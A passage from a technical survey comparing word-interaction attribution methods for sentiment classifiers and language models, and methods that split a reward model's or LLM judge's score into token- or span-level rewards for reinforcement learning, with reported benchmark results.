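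Squaring stops opposite effects from cancelling, so Archipelago finds all three pairs in the majority vote among three pieces of evidence, even though their Shapley interactions are zero. But Archipelago can miss a pair that interacts only in contexts between the two extremes, such as two clauses that interact when "but" connects them, unless a later verdict on the film overrides both. Merging also loses detail. In the concession game, every pair has derivatives of 0 and 1.5, so Archipelago joins the whole sentence into one group, whose attribution of 1.5 is the sentence's score.

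Tsang and colleagues compared phrase attributions for a BERT classifier with the labels in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences in which every phrase has its own sentiment label. These are the correlations for each method's most extreme attributions (the top and bottom 10%):

| Method | Correlation with phrase labels |
|---|---|
| Archipelago | 0.84 |
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.79 |
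| Integrated gradients | 0.74 |
| Deleting the phrase from the full text | 0.64 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.29 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.13 |
| Shapley interaction | −0.02 |

The labels describe the sentiment of each phrase by itself. Archipelago gives the classifier the phrase surrounded by filler, so its high correlation mostly means that the classifier rates isolated phrases as people do. Interaction indices measure something different, so these labels cannot be used to test how well they measure it.

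### Splitting a network's activity

Contextual decomposition scores a phrase without masking anything. Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed it for LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word and updates a memory as it goes. The analyst picks a phrase of consecutive words. At each step t, the method divides the network's internal state h into two parts,

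$$h_t=\beta_t+\gamma_t$$

where β comes from the phrase alone and γ contains everything that involves any other word.

An LSTM updates its memory by multiplying vectors. If each factor is a sum of a phrase part and an outside part, the product expands into four terms:

$$(\beta+\gamma)(\beta'+\gamma')=\beta\beta'+\beta\gamma'+\gamma\beta'+\gamma\gamma'$$

The method assigns ββ′ to the phrase and the other three terms to γ. The network also applies S-shaped functions, which do not distribute over sums, so the method averages each term's contribution over the orders in which the terms could be added. This amounts to a Shapley value with at most four players. The network's last layer then turns the final β into the phrase's score.

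Subtracting the scores of "not" and "good" from the score of "not good" gives their interaction. The term γ includes all effects between the phrase and the rest of the text, so the phrase's score does not show which outside word changed its role. The formulas also depend on the LSTM's architecture.

The most demanding test used reviews whose sentiment changes partway through. One review praises the actress Robin Tunney, then says after "but" that her choices are getting harder and harder to understand. Murdoch and colleagues searched the Treebank for reviews containing a passage, one third to two thirds as long as the review, with the opposite label from the full review. A good phrase score should separate the positive passages from the negative ones. They measured this separation with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two groups' cumulative score distributions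 and runs from 0 to 1.

Contextual decomposition scored 0.74, gradient × input 0.61, leave-one-out 0.58, integrated gradients 0.33, and an earlier method for LSTMs 0. Integrated gradients gave negative scores to 87% of the positive passages.

This is good evidence that the method can find praise inside a negative review, but weaker evidence about how the praise affected the verdict, because the labels again describe each passage by itself. In the version of the concession game where the full sentence scores 3, the complaint about the plot raises the score, so a method that measures effects in context should give the complaint a positive score even though its label is negative.

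Murdoch and colleagues also extracted interactions from negated phrases such as "isn't a bad film" and "isn't very interesting". Contextual decomposition clearly separated positive cases from negative ones, while leave-one-out scores for the two groups overlapped around zero. The β vectors for "not bad" were close to those for "never dull" and "never fails", so the LSTM had learned something general about negated criticism. The LSTM was 87.2% accurate and would not be used as a judge today.

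### Trees of phrases

Hierarchical methods score single words, then short phrases, then longer ones, up to the whole sentence. The invented scores for "not really funny" and "really not funny" show what this adds:

| Level | "not really funny" | "really not funny" |
|---|---|---|
| Word | "funny": 2 | "funny": 2 |
| Phrase | "really funny": 3 | "not funny": −1.5 |
| Whole | −1 | −2.5 |

The Shapley values of these phrases did not show the change in scope, which is easy to see here. In one phrase, "really" strengthens praise that "not" then reverses, and in the other it strengthens criticism.

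Chandan Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended contextual decomposition to feed-forward and convolutional networks. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, considered the method hard to adapt to self-attention, the mechanism that current language models use. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, point out that these successors also let only neighbouring words form a group. The four words that interacted in the trolley puzzle could therefore be grouped only along with every word between them.

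Sampling and occlusion, by Xisen Jin and colleagues, needs only the judge's scores and a language model. It replaces the words near a phrase with plausible alternatives, measures how much masking the phrase changes the score, and averages over many replacements. Suppose "good" adds 2 after most words but lowers the score by 1 after "not", and the language model puts "not" before it a tenth of the time. The score for "good" is then 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.7, even if the actual sentence contains "not good". The reversal appears in the score for the whole phrase "not good". Like the other tree methods, sampling and occlusion handles only consecutive words.

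### Second derivatives

Integrated Hessians, from Janizek and colleagues, looks for interactions inside the network with calculus. Integrated gradients gives "fails" a credit by adding up slopes along a path from filler to the text. Applying the same method again, this time to that credit, measures how much of it depends on "never". For two inputs i and j, the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta$$

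Here f is the model's output, x holds the embeddings of the text, and x′ holds those of the filler. The method produces a table with one entry for each ordered pair of inputs and one for each single input. The entries add up to the change in the model's output between filler and text. The table has no entries for triples, so the method spreads a three-way effect, such as the concession, over pairs and single words.

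Even when an effect is purely pairwise, the table credits part of it to the individual inputs. For x₁x₂, with both inputs at 1 and filler at 0, the second derivative is 1 and the integral is 1/4. The pair appears twice in the table, so it receives 1/2. The other half goes to the two single entries, although neither input has an effect alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) describe this as leakage in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*. In their example, x₁ + x₁x₂², the single entries receive five ninths of the interaction.

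Many networks also consist of straight-line pieces (ReLU units), whose second derivatives are zero. Janizek and colleagues replace these pieces with smooth curves when they compute the explanation, so they explain a slightly different network from the one that produced the score.

Their examples still show how interactions can help locate judge error. DistilBERT rated "this movie was not bad" positive with 98.2% confidence, and its interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network rated the same sentence negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and "bad". In another review, several negative adjectives interacted positively with each other, as "dull" and "boring" do above.

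Baniecki and colleagues avoid the leakage by keeping word i in the text while they mask and restore the others. They record how i's credit changes and divide the change among the other words with the Shapley value. In the "never fails" game, the credit of "fails" starts at −1, its effect alone, and "never" adds 2, for a total of 1. This breakdown shows that "fails" counts as praise only because of "never", which the total alone doesn't show. The procedure works with any attribution method that works on masked text.

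Some of these methods give directional results, so the influence of "never" on the credit of "fails" can differ from the reverse. This difference does not show which word grammatically modifies the other. With Shapley credits, the two influences are always equal. Integrated gradients assigns one third of the interaction x₁x₂² to x₁ and two thirds to x₂ because x₂ is squared, not because one input modifies the other.

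Baniecki and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They labelled two to four interacting pairs in each of a few prompts, including a sarcastic complaint about a software update and a patient's false positive for malignant tumours. In a radiology report, "pulmonary" gained importance when "embolism" was present. They describe this part of their work as a qualitative showcase. They also averaged credits over up to 100 generated tokens, so a pair that matters for one word of the answer could almost disappear. This would not happen with a judge's one-word verdict.

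*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses second derivatives, and is designed for language models that generate text one token at a time. It combines the derivatives with a filter for causal influence and a measure of how much information each token contributes. The calculation takes account of curvature, but it produces only one score per token, so the output cannot show which words interacted. The method also takes more time and memory than simpler ones, and becomes less efficient on long texts.

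### AND and OR

A Möbius coefficient describes an AND interaction, which has an effect only when all its members are present. This is an awkward way to describe redundancy. If "superb" and "excellent" score 2 each and 2.5 together, the AND description consists of two effects of 2 and a correction of −1.5. An OR interaction has an effect when at least one member is present, so the same scores can be described by 0.5 for each word and an OR effect of 1.5, with no negative effects. AND-OR methods allow both kinds of interaction and look for the combination with the smallest total of absolute effects. In this example that total is 2.5, compared with 5.5 for AND alone.

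That rule does not always pick one answer. Two descriptions of "not good" reproduce all its scores and have the same total:

| Effect | AND only | AND and OR |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| "good" | 2 | 0 |
| At least one word present | 0 | 2 |
| Both words present | −3 | −1 |
| Sum of absolute effects | 5.5 | 5.5 |

"Good" has its own effect in one description and none in the other. An analyst therefore shouldn't treat the listed effects as the only possible account of what the model does.

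A perfect match to the masked scores is not evidence for such a list either, because every value function has an exact Möbius decomposition. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proves a more interesting claim, that a few AND interactions are enough, under three conditions. The network must have no interactions above a certain order, its average output must rise as more of the input is kept, and masking must not reduce that output too sharply. A judge that gives every half-masked response the lowest grade would violate the last condition, so the proof may not cover the judges used in training.

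Lou, Yan and colleagues (2026) used AND-OR interactions to compare language models in *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference*. They took 20 sentence openings from financial texts and 20 from Wikipedia, chose ten words in each, and ran all 1,024 masked versions of each opening through pairs of open models with up to 14 billion parameters. The score was the log-odds of a next token that both models ranked highly. An interaction counted as shared if both models had it with the same sign.

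Models had 2 to 22 shared interactions for a prediction, and 58 to 78 unshared ones. The shared ones were stronger and tended to involve fewer words. Among the more advanced models, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score on the financial texts, according to the paper's measure.

That measure compares net sums. If the shared effects add up to 3, and the unshared ones are +5 and −4, the shared portion is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%, even though the unshared effects total 9 in absolute size. Lou and colleagues regard effects that cancel as something like noise, which is plausible but hard to establish from the scores alone. They also count single words as interactions of order one, so some of the agreement may only mean that two models respond to individual words in the same way. Choosing a token that both models score highly also makes agreement more likely.

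The choice of which words can be masked matters for the kinds of language discussed earlier. In longer prompts, Lou and colleagues excluded words with little content, such as conjunctions and prepositions, from masking, so "but" and "if" stayed in every masked version. Fixing "but" in the concession game turns the three-way effect into a pairwise effect of 1.5 between the clauses. The explanation would then show that the clauses interact without showing that "but" is the reason.

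### Do interactions follow grammar?

Jumelet and Zuidema tested interaction methods on artificial languages, where the correct answer is known. They trained small LSTMs to distinguish well-formed strings from strings with one error, and the networks reached 100% accuracy. One language consisted of properly nested round and square brackets, so each bracket should interact most strongly with its partner. They ranked that interaction among all of the bracket's interactions, from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest. Random interaction scores would give an average rank of about 0.5.

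They then tried a version of the test on English, using RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained to judge whether sentences are acceptable. They measured how strongly each word interacted with its grammatical parent, the word it depends on in a parse of the sentence.

| Text and filler | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Integrated Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, zero vector | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
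| Brackets, the other type of bracket | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Brackets, resampled by overall frequency | 0.88 | 0.88 | – |
| Brackets, resampled to fit the kept symbols | 0.99 | 0.99 | – |
| English, zero vector | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| English, padding token | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| English, resampled by overall frequency | 0.71 | 0.70 | – |

Swapping bracket types is a convenient test that has no equivalent in English. It works because changing one bracket breaks the string, but changing its partner as well repairs it. If a valid string scores 1 and a broken one 0, the derivative in the full string is 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2 for a matching pair, and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for any other pair.

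The zero vector was close to chance on brackets but among the best fillers for English, so a filler's performance on an artificial language is a poor guide to its performance on a real one. Archipelago scored between 0.25 and 0.55 on brackets, depending on the filler. The two Shapley indices scored well above chance on English. Even a perfect method would not score 1 there, because it can be useful for a model to combine words that are not directly linked in the parse.

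Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024), in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, looked for similar patterns in GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in missing ones. Their version of the Shapley-Taylor index compares the model's predictions when two tokens are both present, when either is removed, and when both are removed. The index reports only the size of the joint effect, so it counts both reversal and redundancy as strong interactions and cannot tell them apart.

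Position mattered most. Interactions were weaker when the two tokens were farther from each other or from the token being predicted. Among pairs at the same distances, tokens closer in the parse interacted more, especially in BERT. Tokens within idioms and other fixed expressions also interacted more than average in BERT, but in GPT-2 they did so only at longer distances.

By contrast, in a multilingual model tested on English, German and Turkish, pieces of a single word interacted less than other neighbouring tokens did. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the rest of the word makes a missing piece easy to guess, so removing it changes little. If so, a weak interaction does not mean that the model treats the pieces separately. A strong interaction can also come from redundancy or position, so interaction strength does not reliably show whether tokens form a linguistic unit.

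### The problem of masked text

People don't normally write sentences with gaps, such as "Her acting ___ fails to impress", so a judge's score may reflect the gap as well as the missing word. This is a serious problem for interactions because, in a text of more than two parts, all four scores used to compute a pair's Möbius coefficient come from masked versions.

The two independent remarks from the start scored 0.2 with both masked, 1.7 and 1.0 with one kept, and 2.5 together, so they had no interaction. If the judge subtracted 1 from any text with a gap, the scores would become −0.8, 0.7, 0 and 2.5, and the joint effect would be 2.5 − 0.7 − 0 − 0.8 = 1. The acting and the script would seem to support each other, but the effect would come entirely from the penalty for gaps.

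One response is to fill the gaps left by removed words with sampled words. Jumelet and Zuidema distinguish two ways of doing this. Sampling without regard to the remaining words takes little compute but can still produce nonsense. Sampling words that fit the context produces more natural text and gave a nearly perfect result on brackets, though they did not try this method on English.

Sampling to fit the context can put back the information that the analyst meant to remove. In "never fails", restoring "never" raises the score from −1 to 2. If a language model fills the gap with "never" half the time and with a neutral word otherwise, the measured effect falls from 3 to 1.5. Jumelet and Zuidema cite an argument from research on causality that removing a feature should break its link with the others, which would rule out this kind of sampling. Independent sampling is better for measuring how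 the judge uses a word, while context-sensitive sampling is better for measuring what the word adds to the information already in the text.

Another reply is to test an explanation on masked versions it was not fitted to, as SPEX and ProxySPEX do. This guards against overfitting, but not against errors caused by the filler. An explanation that includes the false interaction of 1 between acting and script would still predict the new masked scores perfectly, because the judge penalises the gaps in those versions too.

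Natural edits are a better check. Synonyms provided this check in the trolley puzzle, and four ordinary sentences provided it for the film that "never fails to impress". An analyst can find candidate interactions by masking, repeat the calculation with a second filler, then rewrite the text to test the few that matter. If an interaction changes sign with the filler and has no effect in the rewritten sentences, it is probably a product of the masking.

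### What readers can use

Long lists of interactions are also hard to read. Lou and colleagues report that a prompt usually yields 50 to 150 interactions from only ten words. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that higher-order explanations put a greater burden on the user. Their method helps a little by letting a reader start with one word's credit and then see which other words changed it. Archipelago's published sentiment examples use only the three strongest pairs and merge those that overlap. Trees avoid overlapping groups but leave out distant pairs.

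There is little evidence on how people read these explanations. Tsang and colleagues call their attributions more interpretable because they match sentiment labels, but matching labels does not test how people read them. Singh, Murdoch and Yu tested their hierarchical method on people and report that it helped participants identify the more accurate of two networks and trust a network's outputs more. Identifying the better network is useful, but greater trust is harder to interpret because a convincing explanation of a bad judgment could also produce it.

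A more direct experiment would ask readers to predict how an edit changes the score. For example, it could use the version of the concession sentence that scores 3 and ask what happens if the writer cuts the clause about the plot. Readers shown additive credits would see −1 for that clause and would probably expect the score to rise. Readers shown phrase scores of 3 for the whole sentence and 2 for "but the acting is superb" could work out that the score would fall to 2.

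## Turning a judge's score into rewards for spans

When credits for spans are used as training rewards instead of explanations, crediting the wrong span changes what the policy writes. Developers can avoid this risk by not dividing the score, but a single score for a whole response gives little information about which parts were good.

### One score for many tokens

Two reinforcement learning algorithms recur in this research, and they handle an undivided score differently. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assigns the score as a reward at the last token and gives no reward before it. It also trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward-to-go at each token, which is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end. PPO reinforces a token when the rewards are higher than the critic predicted. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has no critic and gives every token in a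 response the same number, called the advantage. The advantage is the response's score minus the average score for a group of responses to the same prompt, and this difference is usually divided by the group's standard deviation.

An undivided score still favours good phrases in the long run, because they turn up more often in high-scoring responses. But this can take many responses. Suppose a phrase raises the score by 0.5, other differences between responses give the scores a standard deviation of 2, and 8 of 16 responses contain the phrase. The expected difference in average score between responses with and without the phrase is 0.5, with a standard error of 1, so the effect is too small to distinguish from chance variation. It would take about 256 responses for the effect to reach twice its standard error.

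Long outputs make the problem worse, because more decisions share the same score. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, Zhang (2026) reports that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 writes about 23,000 tokens per problem on a hard mathematics contest. Software agents in one set-up averaged about 131,000 tokens over 64 turns. With one score per run, a wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

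A dense reward replaces some of this noise with an estimate of each part's effect. The six methods below get that estimate from an existing judge, so nobody has to label spans by hand.

### Sharing out the final score

The simplest approach gives each token a share of the final score. In 2024, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, took the shares from the reward model's attention weights, which control how much each token feeds into the model's output. Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), pays token t

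$$r_t=\alpha_t\,R,\qquad \sum_t\alpha_t=1$$

where R is the score of the whole response and α is the attention that the final position pays to token t in the last layer, averaged over the attention heads. The reward model computes these weights anyway, so the extra cost is almost zero. The shares depend on later text, since they come from a pass over the finished response.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. If a response scores 2 despite a serious factual error, the tokens containing the error still receive a positive reward, which is large if the reward model gave them large attention weights. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that signed attribution methods might do better but would require more computation.

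Grad2Reward, from Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, shares out the verdicts of an LLM judge that checks responses against a rubric. The judge answers true or false to each criterion. For every criterion that the response meets, the method computes the gradient of the log-probability of "true" with respect to each token's embedding e, multiplies the two, and passes the results through a softmax:

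$$b_t=e_t\cdot\nabla_{e_t}\log p(\text{true}),\qquad r_t=w\,\frac{\exp(b_t/\tau)}{\sum_k\exp(b_k/\tau)}$$

Here w is the criterion's weight and τ is a temperature that controls how concentrated the shares are. The method adds these rewards over all criteria and divides by the sum of the positive weights. The method requires one backward pass through the judge for each criterion met.

The products b can be positive or negative, but the softmax makes every token's share of the reward positive. If three tokens have b = 2, 0 and −1 and the temperature is 1, they receive 84%, 11% and 4% of the reward, even though the last token made "true" less likely. A token's reward for a criterion is negative only if the criterion has a negative weight, which a rubric might assign to a fault. If the response fails a criterion, no token receives any reward for it, so the method doesn't show which passage caused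 the failure.

Grad2Reward then replaces the single GRPO score with each token's reward-to-go and subtracts the average over all tokens in the group. This makes the result depend partly on a token's position. Suppose every response to a prompt scores 1, and each response's score is divided equally among its tokens. The reward-to-go falls from 1 at the first token to nearly 0 at the last, with an average of about 0.5. Training would therefore reinforce the first half of every response and suppress the second half, whereas ordinary GRPO would make no update because all the responses have the same score.

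Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, developed process-to-token attribution (P2T) for mathematical reasoning. The judge is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution separately. P2T estimates how much the score R of step s would change if a padding token replaced token i, then adds a bonus in proportion to the size of that change:

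$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R_s\cdot(e_i-e_{\text{pad}}),\qquad r_i=R_s\Bigl(1+\eta\,\frac{|I_i|}{\sum_j|I_j|}\Bigr)$$

The sum runs over the tokens in the step, and η is 0.5 by default. The method adds r to the ordinary GRPO advantage. One forward and one backward pass give the estimates for all the tokens. The process reward model reads from left to right, so a token's reward depends on the rest of its own step but not on later steps.

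P2T makes small adjustments. In a 50-token step that scores 1, every token earns a base reward of 1, and the bonuses add up to 0.5, or 0.01 per token on average. A token with a fifth of the total influence earns 1.1. P2T uses the absolute value of each token's influence, so a token that lowered a good step's score still earns a bonus. Wu and colleagues tried a version that keeps the sign, and it did worse.

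### Paying for changes in the score

Other methods pay a part for what it changes, so one response can contain both rewards and penalties. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, use the change in the reward model's score as each token is added:

$$r_t=R(y_{\le t})-R(y_{\le t-1})$$

Here y≤t is the response up to token t. A reward model normally applies a small output layer to its internal state at the last token. RED (reward redistribution) applies the same layer at every token, so a single pass gives the score of every prefix and the method needs no extra training. (Zhang's survey instead describes a separately trained probe, which is not how the original paper defines the method.)

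Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. An undivided reward of 0.8 is given at the end, while RED gives "Yes" a larger reward than any other token. RED's rewards add up to the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone.

A token's RED reward never depends on later text, so the reward for a concession is fixed before "but" appears. If a prefix scores the same as a text with its later parts masked, then in the earlier game for "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb", the plot clause gets a reward of −2, "but" gets 0 and the acting clause gets 3.5. The acting clause's reward is the sum of its own effect of 2 and the entire three-way effect of 1.5.

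Shapley credit Assignment Rewards (SCAR), from Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, pays each unit its Shapley value at the token that completes it. Removed units become blank spaces. The full reward mixes these payments with the undivided score:

$$r_t=\alpha\,\phi_i\,[t\text{ ends unit }i]+(1-\alpha)\,R\,[t\text{ is last}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Cao and colleagues set α to 0.8 or 1, depending on the task. A unit's credit can be negative. It also depends on later text, because the average covers contexts that include later units.

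SCAR defines the score of an empty response as 0 instead of measuring it. Because a reward model's scale has no fixed zero, this can distort the credits. Adding 5 points to all of the model's scores would raise the credit of each unit in a ten-unit response by 0.5, turning a credit of −0.3 into +0.2. Subtracting the filler score, as is usual, would prevent this.

### Choosing the units

Computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating every combination of units, so SCAR uses larger units for longer responses. Very short responses can use single tokens as units. For medium-length responses, a grammatical parser groups tokens into phrases, and for long ones each sentence is a unit.

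SCAR also replaces the Shapley value with the Owen value, which applies when the units belong to groups. The Owen value averages only over orders that keep each group's members together, so while the method examines one group's members, every other group is either wholly present or wholly absent. With nested groups, the number of reward-model calls grows with the square of the number of units, instead of doubling with each added unit.

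The grouping changes the credits. Suppose a parser puts "but" and the acting clause in one group and the plot clause in another. The Owen value leaves out the two orders in which the plot clause arrives between them, and the credits become:

| | Shapley value | Owen value |
|---|---|---|
| plot clause | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| "but" | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| acting clause | 2.5 | 2.375 |

The Owen value now divides the three-way effect of 1.5 equally between the two groups, then equally among the members of each group, so the plot clause gets half and the other two clauses get a quarter each. Grammar influences the division only through the grouping. The Owen value cannot represent that "but" changes the weight of the clause before it.

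Using larger units saves computation. On summaries of up to 53 tokens, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with single tokens and 7 with phrases. The reward curves were similar, but each version was run only once.

RED and SCAR share a weakness in that both score incomplete text. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, a research proposal by one of SCAR's developers, criticises earlier dense rewards for scoring partial responses, because reward models are trained on complete ones. SCAR also scores partial responses, and those with gaps in the middle may differ even more from the training data than those that stop early. Cao and colleagues list among their limitations the assumption that the reward model can score partial text.

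### Weighting the policy's own update

The methods so far estimate how a token affects the judge. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) presents DATC, a method that also accounts for the other tokens the policy could have written. DATC estimates how the score would change if an update made the chosen token more likely.

At each position, the policy gives every candidate token b a probability p(b). DATC uses the reward model's gradient to estimate C(b), the gain from writing b instead of the policy's average choice. The credit of the chosen token a is

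$$d_t=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Bigl[p(a)\,C(a)-\sum_b p(b)^2\,C(b)\Bigr]$$

where σ is the scale that GRPO uses to normalise scores. The sum appears because making one token more likely makes the others less likely. DATC then multiplies the response's GRPO advantage A by a weight for each token:

$$A_t=A\cdot T\cdot\operatorname{softmax}_t(A\,d/\tau)$$

T is the number of tokens, so the weights average 1. The largest weights go to tokens whose reinforcement should raise the score if the response scored above its group, or to tokens whose suppression should raise it if the response scored below. The credit d can be negative, but the final advantage always has the same sign as A. The main experiments keep every weight between ¼ and 4.

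DATC gives little credit where the policy was almost certain what to write. Suppose the policy has two candidates, the chosen one is better by 2.5, and σ is 1. The chosen candidate's credit is 0.48 if the policy gave it a probability of 60%, but only 0.0005 at 99%. A "not" that the policy was almost certain to write would therefore get almost no credit, however much it matters to the judge. This is sensible for training, since there is little to learn at that position, but it makes the weights a poor explanation of the score.

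The gradient comes from the finished response, so the weights depend on later text. DATC also requires the policy and the reward model to use the same tokens. It used 5.7% to 9.1% more total GPU time than GRPO.

| Method | What sets a token's or span's credit | Can credit be negative? | Does it depend on later text? | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | share of the reward model's attention | only if the whole score is negative | yes | almost none |
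| RED | change in score when the token is added | yes | no | scores read at every token in one pass |
| SCAR | Shapley or Owen value | yes | yes | many reward-model calls per response |
| Grad2Reward | softmax of gradient times embedding | only for criteria with negative weights | yes | one backward pass per criterion met |
| P2T | step score plus a bonus for the size of the gradient estimate | only if the step's score is negative | within the same step | one forward and one backward pass |
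| DATC | estimated gain from making the token more likely | only if the response is below its group's average | yes | 5.7–9.1% more GPU time |

### Results with reward models

Chan and colleagues, in the ABC study, and Cao and colleagues, in the SCAR study, trained policies on three similar tasks: writing positive film reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and giving users helpful answers. Both groups used PPO for all runs, including those that split the score evenly over all tokens. In both studies, GPT-2 wrote the reviews and the 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA wrote the answers. The 6-billion-parameter GPT-J wrote the summaries in the ABC study, and the 1-billion-parameter Pythia wrote them in the SCAR study.

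| Task and study | Reward at the end | Even split | Study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, ABC | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries, ABC | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Answers, ABC | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |
| Reviews, SCAR | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries, SCAR | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Answers, SCAR | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

The ABC figures are average rewards during training, and the SCAR figures are test rewards after training. Both methods had the highest reward in every row. On reviews, ABC reached the same reward as ordinary PPO in fewer than half as many steps.

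The even split gave less consistent results. In the ABC study it helped with answers and hurt with reviews, while in the SCAR study it did the opposite, even though Cao and colleagues reused Chan and colleagues' code for both tasks. Part of the difference may be because one study measured reward during training and the other measured it afterward. For answers in the ABC study, the even split accounted for 0.66 of the 0.77-point gain, so most of the improvement did not require knowing which tokens mattered.

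Other judges also preferred the results of dense rewards, though less strongly than the training rewards suggest. AlpacaEval, an automatic comparison of responses by a language model, preferred ABC's answers to ordinary PPO's 69% of the time. For SCAR, Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 1,000 summaries and GPT-4 Turbo compared 1,000 answers:

| SCAR compared with | Summaries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 61.2% | 56.3% |
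| ABC | 60.3% | 54.9% |

For summaries, SCAR's average reward was 2.75 higher than ordinary PPO's. Under the standard rule for reward models, a gap of that size in a single pair means a 94% chance of being preferred, well above the observed 61%. SCAR's summaries also did better with an outside judge, but much of the extra reward apparently reflects preferences specific to the reward model.

RED shows a similar gap between reward and judged quality. Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with PPO on general questions, and GPT-4 compared their responses with those of each starting model:

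| Policy | Reward, PPO | Reward, RED | Wins minus losses, PPO | Wins minus losses, RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.46 | 3.48 | 2 points | 39 points |
| LLaMA 3 | 3.97 | 5.63 | 12.5 points | 13 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.16 | 4.50 | 6.5 points | 5 points |

RED raised the reward for every model, but only the oldest model improved much in GPT-4's comparisons. The newer two won more comparisons but also lost more. On LLaMA and LLaMA 3, ABC did worse than ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues attribute this to attention weights being a poor guide to the reward model's judgment.

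Faster optimisation can also magnify a conflict between objectives. In one safety experiment, Li and colleagues used RLOO, another algorithm without a critic, to train a policy to balance a helpfulness score against a harm score. RED raised average helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27, but the share of safe responses fell from 44% to 37%. With PPO, safety improved or stayed about the same in all four comparisons.

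### Results on rubrics and mathematics

Zhang and colleagues tested Grad2Reward on two sets of medical questions, HealthBench and RaR-Medicine, and two sets of academic questions, ResearchQA and RaR-Science. A frozen copy of the starting policy served as the judge during training, and a larger model, Qwen3-30B, graded the results. The next table gives the scores for the smallest and largest policies. RuscaRL also uses undivided scores, but it guides the policy's exploration by showing it parts of the rubric.

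| Policy and training | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine | ResearchQA | RaR-Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 32.2 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| with GRPO | 39.5 | 32.7 | 53.1 | 41.6 |
| with RuscaRL | 40.7 | 34.3 | 53.9 | 44.1 |
| with Grad2Reward | 44.5 | 35.5 | 55.0 | 43.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 45.5 | 54.9 | 63.3 | 53.6 |
| with GRPO | 47.8 | 56.7 | 65.9 | 54.5 |
| with RuscaRL | 48.6 | 61.1 | 67.0 | 56.2 |
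| with Grad2Reward | 51.1 | 62.1 | 68.9 | 56.7 |

In 24 comparisons, including those with a third policy and a second grader, Grad2Reward beat GRPO every time and RuscaRL 20 times. On the two medical datasets, GRPO took 1.7 to 1.9 times as many steps as Grad2Reward to reach the same level.

Replacing the 1.5-billion-parameter training judge with Qwen3-30B improved the HealthBench score only from 44.5 to 45.9. Either the small model is already a good judge of these criteria, or the gains do not depend much on how accurately the judge assigns credit.

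An ablation gives some evidence that the gradient products matter. When Zhang and colleagues weighted tokens by the size of the gradient alone, HealthBench scores fell to about 38. They present this simpler weighting as an improvement over GRPO, but the GRPO row in their ablation table repeats the untrained model's scores. Compared with the GRPO results above, weighting by gradient size scored lower on HealthBench and RaR-Science and higher on the other two datasets. A comparison with equal weights would have shown how much of Grad2Reward's gain comes from weighting early tokens more heavily.

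For P2T, Wu and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | GRPO with P2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3 | 48.0 | 53.8 |
| LLaMA3.2-3B-Instruct | 19.8 | 26.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 48.8 | 50.4 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking mode | 63.3 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, non-thinking mode | 40.0 | 47.8 | 53.0 |

On one contest, a smaller Qwen model trained with P2T matched GRPO's best accuracy in a third to a quarter as many steps. In another experiment, P2T beat two other token-level methods, averaging 40.7 against 38.4 for SPRO and 36.0 for PRIME.

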